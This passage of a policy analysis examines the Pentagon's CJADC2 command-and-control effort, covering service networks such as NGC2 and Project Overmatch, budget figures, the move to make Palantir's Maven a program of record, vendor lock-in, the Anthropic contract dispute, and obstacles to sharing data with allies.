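It is less clear how well NGC2 exchanges data with the other services. Anduril says that I Corps must coordinate with joint and allied forces across thousands of miles while its communications fail intermittently, but the July test does not settle whether NGC2 can do this. The Army has also built its network on Anduril's Lattice software, while the combatant commands use Palantir's Maven. However, CSIS describes examples published by Palantir in which Maven took in detections from another company's AI system and from drone sensors. These are a vendor's demonstrations, but they show how two services could buy different software and still share a picture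 of the battlefield.

### The Navy's Project Overmatch

Project Overmatch, the Navy's effort, is the hardest of the service projects to judge because most of it is classified. The Navy is developing networks, infrastructure and software to connect ships and Marine units spread over large areas, so that they can keep operating when an enemy disrupts their communications. Navy officials told GAO in 2023 that the project should also improve connections with Army and Air Force equipment, but at that time they were working on gaps specific to the Navy.

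The Navy clearly regards Overmatch as important. The program's largest public budget line quadrupled from $45 million in fiscal 2022 to a requested $181 million in fiscal 2024, according to Sharp and Hacker's figures. But spending on a naval network does not show whether the Army can use its data. GAO gathered only general information about Overmatch in 2023 and did not assess it in detail, so its audits do not establish whether a ship using Overmatch could send a target to an Army rocket launcher. There is therefore less evidence that the Navy is building separately than that the Air Force is.

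### Why CJADC2 has no total cost

Any total cost for CJADC2 depends on which programs are counted. When Sharp and Hacker wrote their brief, the Pentagon had never published a full list. They searched the fiscal 2024 budget request for terms such as "ABMS" and "Overmatch" and found 23 to 25 initiatives that seemed to support JADC2. These totaled between $1.4 billion and $3.5 billion, and almost all of the difference depends on whether one $2.1 billion Space Force line for satellite development is included.

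In March 2023 the Pentagon released its own research and development figure, also $1.4 billion. Sharp and Hacker took the match as support for their method. It is encouraging, but without a list of programs nobody can tell whether the two totals cover the same ones. Under Sharp and Hacker's low estimate, the services' share of the research money rose from 57 percent in fiscal 2022 to 75 percent in the 2024 request, even as the department was promoting a joint concept.

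The fiscal 2027 request would move a lot of money toward shared software. The Pentagon planned to spend about $103 million on its Mission Command Applications program in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in 2026, then asked for more than $2 billion for 2027, according to DefenseScoop (2026). It plans to request over $1.9 billion a year from 2028 through 2031. Budget officials wrote that the money would take the capability from "fragmented deployments" to joint tools, which concedes much of GAO's point. More than $1.5 billion of the 2027 request would expand access to Maven, according to a DefenseScoop passage carried in PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. CSIS puts the total for Maven and the Joint Fires Network at $2.3 billion, which probably includes much of the same money.

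The best-known figures measure different things:

| Amount | What it covers | Type of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1.4 billion | CJADC2 activities, fiscal 2025 | Budget request | GAO |
| $2.3 billion | Maven and the Joint Fires Network, fiscal 2027 | Budget request | CSIS |
| Nearly $1.3 billion, up from $480 million | Palantir's Maven contract, through 2029 | Contract ceiling | DefenseScoop |
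| Up to $1.8 billion | Anduril's NGC2 contract, over five years | Contract maximum, with a base period of $162.8 million | Lawrence |

Adding these amounts together would be misleading. A budget request can include money the department will later spend through one of the contracts, so a sum could count the same dollars twice. A ceiling is also only the most the government may order. The one-year request for Maven access is larger than the entire ceiling on the Maven contract, so the department would presumably have to raise the ceiling again or use another contract.

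Congress had not settled the fiscal 2027 budget by early autumn, and it had not passed a defense authorization act when the Congressional Research Service (2026) reviewed the request in September. In August, *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (McDougal, 2026) reported signs that appropriators expected to put off full-year decisions until well into the new fiscal year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion, almost exactly what the president requested, but that total does not determine Maven's share. A stopgap budget generally keeps programs at about the previous year's rate. That would hurt a program expected to grow from $240 million to more than $2 billion far more than one with a steady budget.

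### The Pentagon's reply

The Pentagon usually answers that CJADC2 is a concept, not a program. That is a good reason not to give it a single price, because the services would need radios and command software even without the concept.

It is a weaker answer to GAO's main recommendation, which asks for a framework to show whether investments fit the goals and how much progress they have produced. The department could measure progress on a concept, for instance by counting how many types of weapon in the Pacific can accept a target from another service's sensor.

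The department partially agreed with that recommendation. It said the defense secretary could evaluate the services' work through capability portfolio management, in which officials review related programs as a group. The department had not fully set up this process for CJADC2 but expected it to provide the necessary information as it matured. GAO replied that the process could largely satisfy the recommendation if it included clear guidance for investments and an accurate way to track progress.

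The department fully accepted GAO's other two recommendations, to share lessons from experiments more widely and to identify and address the main obstacles to the effort. GAO's page still listed all three as open in July 2026, fifteen months after the audit. GAO keeps a recommendation open until it confirms enough action to close it, so the department may have done work that the page does not show. But Feinberg does not seem to have thought portfolio reviews were enough. According to DefenseScoop, his March memo said the department needed to "re-focus the management" of CJADC2 and asked for a plan with "clear accountability for results".

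## The case for one platform and one office, and the objections to it

In his memo of March 9, 2026, Steve Feinberg called for AI-enabled decision-making to become "the cornerstone" of the CJADC2 strategy. He ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, but only asked for advice on whether one manager should run CJADC2 across the department. The management question matters more for CJADC2 than Maven's status does, because the services still buy most of the equipment that Maven has to connect to.

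The memo followed a reorganization in August 2025, when Feinberg moved the CDAO out of his own office and put it under Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. He gave Michael 120 days to recommend a future for Maven, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Pentagon’s AI Transition Puts Emil Michael on 120-Day Clock* (2025). Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, the 2017 program that produced the software, warned that troops would take the move as a sign that AI was no longer a priority. DefenseScoop's *DOD maps out plan for new enterprise command-and-control program office, C2 suite* reported that by early 2026 officials were planning an "Enterprise C2 Suite". It would combine Maven with the Edge Data Mesh, software that moves data among units near the front, in a single program under one office.

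### What Feinberg ordered

Feinberg gave almost two dozen instructions, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. Several change who controls Maven. Since 2022 the CDAO had shared responsibility for Maven with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and drone imagery. The CDAO paid for the licenses and managed the text functions, while the agency produced the computer-vision models. Feinberg told the agency to hand its administration and oversight of the platform to the CDAO. He also made Michael's staff responsible for authorizing Maven, which means deciding whether it is secure enough to run on military networks.

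He asked Michael to write an "Acceleration Plan" for CJADC2 as a whole. Michael had to assess whether the department needed a "Direct Reporting Program Manager", who would presumably answer to the department's top leaders instead of to a service. He also had to consider whether a CJADC2 program office should become Maven's permanent home.

The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that it met the September deadline. With eight days left, Harper still described the transition as something Feinberg had ordered, and Vincent (2026) did the same in late November in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Officials may have finished the transition quietly or taken more time. Feinberg had allowed Michael's staff to adjust the timeline if a task would harm the delivery of Maven to troops.

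Michael's plan is no easier to trace. In August, five months after the memo, a Pentagon official said the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options", which suggests it had not yet chosen a CJADC2 manager. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported that Army Col. Molly Solsbury had taken the narrower job of running Maven. Anonymous sources said she was also steering the work toward an enterprise office. By November 24, a source had told Vincent that Solsbury no longer held the post, and Pentagon spokespersons would not say who did.

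The department had also renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, in line with President Trump's instruction that agencies stop using the term "artificial intelligence", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Stanley still runs the office, and the department said its programs would continue without interruption.

Congress also has to provide the money. *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill, dates from November 15, six weeks into the fiscal year, and the committee had not yet voted on it. In its statement on the bill, the committee complained about the slow procurement of innovative technologies and argued that progress depends on steady funding, not "one-time infusions of cash". Feinberg makes much the same argument for Maven, although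 the committee's passage was about areas such as munitions, drones and shipbuilding.

### The services sign up

The services have meanwhile kept adopting Maven. On October 1 the Marine Corps extended its licenses so that authorized personnel at every level of the covered commands can have accounts (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). A source told Vincent that this includes the secret and top secret versions. Each command has to name someone to lead the work.

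The Coast Guard is at an earlier stage. It is a military service but belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, and it included Maven in a November plan for its future force. *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) also describes Coastal Sentinel, a separate Coast Guard network for linking the service's existing sensors. Work on its first phase should begin in San Diego in fiscal 2027. A service can evidently adopt the common platform and still build its own system, which would recreate the old problem of unconnected networks unless Coastal Sentinel's data reaches Maven.

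Staffs are also using Maven for more kinds of work. Stanley said in September that the department had found uses for it in logistics, force readiness and budgeting (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

### What one office could do

Feinberg's first argument for program status was that it would put Maven in the department's five-year spending plan, so its managers could hire, test and schedule upgrades with some confidence about the next budget. He also expected "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear lines of accountability. Northern Command welcomed the change, expecting "long-term stability and dedicated resources".

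Emelia Probasco, whose study of the XVIII Airborne Corps is the source of Maven's best-known result, told DefenseScoop that program-of-record status works mainly as a signal to the services, which tend not to organize training and maintenance for a tool until they see that it has that status. She blamed the lack of that status for Maven's shortage of computing power and lack of formal training. The training gap seems to me the most urgent of these problems because Maven has more than 100,000 users, and those without formal training may not know when to doubt what the software shows them.

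A separate argument, for a single CJADC2 manager, is that the cross-functional team cannot make a service change its plans. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that a manager would provide accountability, "which seems to have been missing", and would force decisions about priorities. For example, a manager could decide whether Central Command and European Command each need their own system for sharing data with allies.

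This depends on what the manager controls. A manager with authority over Maven alone could improve Maven but could not make the Navy change a data link. A manager who could withhold money from service programs would have real power over CJADC2, and the services would probably resist. Feinberg asked Michael to assess the job's "scope", so he had apparently not decided how much authority the manager would have.

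### Open DAGIR and the case for many systems

Two years before the memo, the CDAO was arguing for a different approach. In 2023 it had begun work on a "data integration layer" to connect the department's data sources. After a change of leadership, officials instead described the layer as a computing environment that connects data held in many separate systems. They told GAO that the department would have no single data repository or integration layer "of any kind".

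In May 2024 the office announced Open DAGIR, short for Open Data and Applications Government-owned Interoperable Repositories. It has three parts:

- Shared infrastructure that can take on new software quickly.
- Applications that the government licenses from companies.
- A purchasing process for testing new tools and extending the ones that work.

The government would own the data and the layer that connects the applications, and companies would compete to supply the applications. If one product performed poorly, the department could replace it without rebuilding everything else. However, someone would have to maintain the interfaces, and the services would have to use them. GAO found in January 2025 that several weapons programs had not taken full advantage of open designs, partly because the department gave them too little incentive.

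In practice, Open DAGIR and Maven overlap. In Open DAGIR's first six months, the CDAO created routes for outside companies to put their software on Maven's "government-owned" data environment, according to the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department. The CDAO also used Open DAGIR to award Anduril $100 million for a tactical data mesh, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Advancing CJADC2 With Open DAGIR Work*. An official described the mesh as a bridge between the combatant commands and the services' tactical investments. The planned Enterprise C2 Suite would join Maven to what looks like the same mesh.

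Both sides want many companies' software to work together, so they disagree less than their slogans suggest. They differ over whether everything should connect inside a platform that one company builds. A single office could be justified without a single platform. An office that controls funding might be the best way to make the services adopt open interfaces, since voluntary adoption has been slow.

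### Could the Pentagon replace Palantir?

Officials from several organizations told GAO that they feared "vendor lock", being unable to change suppliers without heavy cost, rework or inconvenience. They had seen the CDAO use one contractor's AI software in its experiments. The former defense official said that if Palantir made Maven "the platform of platforms", it would lock in the military "for a decade". Virginia Burger, a former Marine officer and defense policy analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said Maven was now in "as permanent a position as a program can get".

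The best reply is that the government owns the important parts. The Marine Corps message describes Maven as a government-owned, contractor-operated platform containing department-owned data and interfaces. But Stanley called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product" in a public demonstration in March. Both could be accurate if the government owns the data and the environment while Palantir owns the software people use.

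In that case the department could take its data to another company, but it would still have to rebuild the steps by which analysts review detections and staffs choose weapons, and then retrain the users. Each time Maven replaces an older system, the department also loses a fallback. CDAO officials told GAO that their work to improve interfaces among vendors had been successful, which should help. A more convincing test would be to have a second company run one of Maven's main workflows on the department's own data.

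### The break with Anthropic

In 2026 the department lost Anthropic as a supplier inside Maven. Palantir had announced a partnership in November 2024 to bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, where, according to CSIS, no other leading AI company had put its models.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over terms while renegotiating a July 2025 contract. The Pentagon wanted to allow "any lawful use" of Claude and to remove terms it had previously accepted, which restricted the model's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labeled the company a "supply chain risk", which requires vendors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using it within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed results by the spring.

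Michael admitted that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor. He said he could not easily turn on other models because classified systems are hard to integrate, and he promised that the department would never again rely on a single vendor. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. The CDAO has a project to put AI agents inside command systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). If the agents take over more of the staff's work, a later change of model could be more disruptive.

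The six months have now passed. In the spring, CSIS could not say which of the new suppliers' models, if any, would reach Maven. Public reporting still does not seem to establish what replaced Claude there or how well the replacement works.

Palantir says its software works with any model. If so, the department can protect itself by keeping two or three ready. But in March its chief executive, Alex Karp, said only that its products would "probably" work with other language models in the future. Only one model had reached the classified networks, so even if the software could switch models, that was of little help.

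Maven had also lost a supplier in 2018, when Google, which had worked on the project at the start, withdrew after its employees protested. Palantir then stepped in. Both disputes were about what the military could do with the technology, so a cheaper or better contract would not have prevented them. Palantir has shown no sign of wanting to leave. If it did, or if it fell out with a later administration, the department would have to replace the software that connects Maven's parts, which is a much larger job than replacing a language model.

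### Would formal status slow Maven down?

Probasco sees the bureaucratic logic of making Maven a program of record, but she is also the main skeptic of the change and worries that it could "squash the innovation". She thinks Maven succeeded because it had "very little structure", and that it would not have grown as it did if the Pentagon had made it a program of record sooner.

Officials of the XVIII Airborne Corps told GAO that they had developed 62 software updates in ten months of a deployment, or about one every five days. The Pentagon would lose that pace if a program office put every update through a long formal test. But the former defense official worried that the department was moving so quickly that it had probably missed security flaws. A sensible office could test a change to a map display lightly and a change to target recognition thoroughly. Feinberg promised rigorous standards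 but did not say, in the parts of the memo that DefenseScoop published, how the department would decide how much testing each change needs.

His permission to adjust deadlines gives current users some protection. Northern Command expected no disruption and Transportation Command had no concerns. Central Command, which relied on Maven in the war with Iran, referred questions to the Pentagon, which would not comment.

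### Secrecy and oversight

The Pentagon gave "operational security" as its reason. The former official was unimpressed, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was posting videos of strikes on Iran at the time. An enemy would probably gain little from learning whether the department had met an administrative deadline, though there are good reasons to hide which data sources a command uses. The department promises clear accountability, so it should at least be able to name Maven's director. Savan Kong, formerly the department's chief experience officer, told Vincent that the director's identity "isn't a minor detail".

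The former official also wanted to know how far Maven would change from a tool for sharing information and finding possible targets into a command-and-control platform on which staffs carry out targeting. In Stanley's demonstration, a user went from a detection to a strike in one system, which suggests that much of this change has already happened.

Burger wants closer scrutiny of ties between technology executives and the Trump administration, and she described Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel, as very close to the vice president. Such ties are a reason to examine the contracts, but they do not show that anyone chose Maven improperly, and its popularity with staffs would be reason enough to choose it.

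Program status may improve oversight, since Congress can question and cut a separate budget line. Probasco expects lawmakers to want more oversight of Maven. Their relationship with the Pentagon is already poor. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), a review of the annual defense policy bill, described a year of public disagreements between the two.

### Obstacles that would remain

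Even if every command used Maven, it could display only the data that people were allowed to put in it. GAO learned of one database that is critical to cooperation among Australia, Britain and the United States but is labeled SECRET/NOFORN, which bars the Australians and the British from seeing it. Maven has a tool that tracks the rules on disclosure to foreigners, processes requests and sends approved material to partners. The tool could speed up decisions, but an official with the right authority still has to make them, and neither the CDAO nor the cross-functional team controls classification policy.

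A CJADC2 manager could do more about proprietary interfaces, for instance by requiring open ones in new contracts. Equipment already in service is harder to deal with. CJADC2 has to link hundreds of critical systems, and where a contractor controls a system's design, the department may have to pay for access or for a workaround.

The intelligence agencies have their own data standards and security rules. GAO found that they often do not provide data to the wider Defense Department, and that the extra coordination could slow a fast-moving operation. The cross-functional team's members have to work within those restrictions, and a new manager in the Pentagon probably would too. It is also unclear how Feinberg's transfer of Maven affects the geospatial agency's own Maven work. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven, asked about this. She read the memo as changing nothing for that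 work, but wanted to check.

Allies decide whom they share data with and choose their own data standards, over which the US has little influence. Suppose Australia and Japan had no sharing agreement, and a Japanese radar detected an enemy warship when the nearest unit able to attack it was an Australian submarine. Japan could send the ship's position to the US, but US staff would have to run two separate networks and pass information between them. Before warning the submarine, an analyst would have to find out whether Japan allowed it, or look for the ship with an American sensor whose data the US could share. Somebody would then have to enter the position in the second network. Better software would not remove this swivel-chair work, because the cause is a missing agreement.

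The number of agreements needed grows quickly as more countries join. The US needs an agreement with each of its *n* partners. For all of them to share one network, each pair of partners needs an agreement too, which adds *n*(*n* − 1)/2. That is one extra agreement for two partners, 10 for five and 45 for ten. A single treaty among many countries can replace most of these, which makes the task easier in an alliance like NATO. In the Pacific, the US relies more on separate alliances with individual countries, so its partners may have to negotiate more of the agreements pair by pair.
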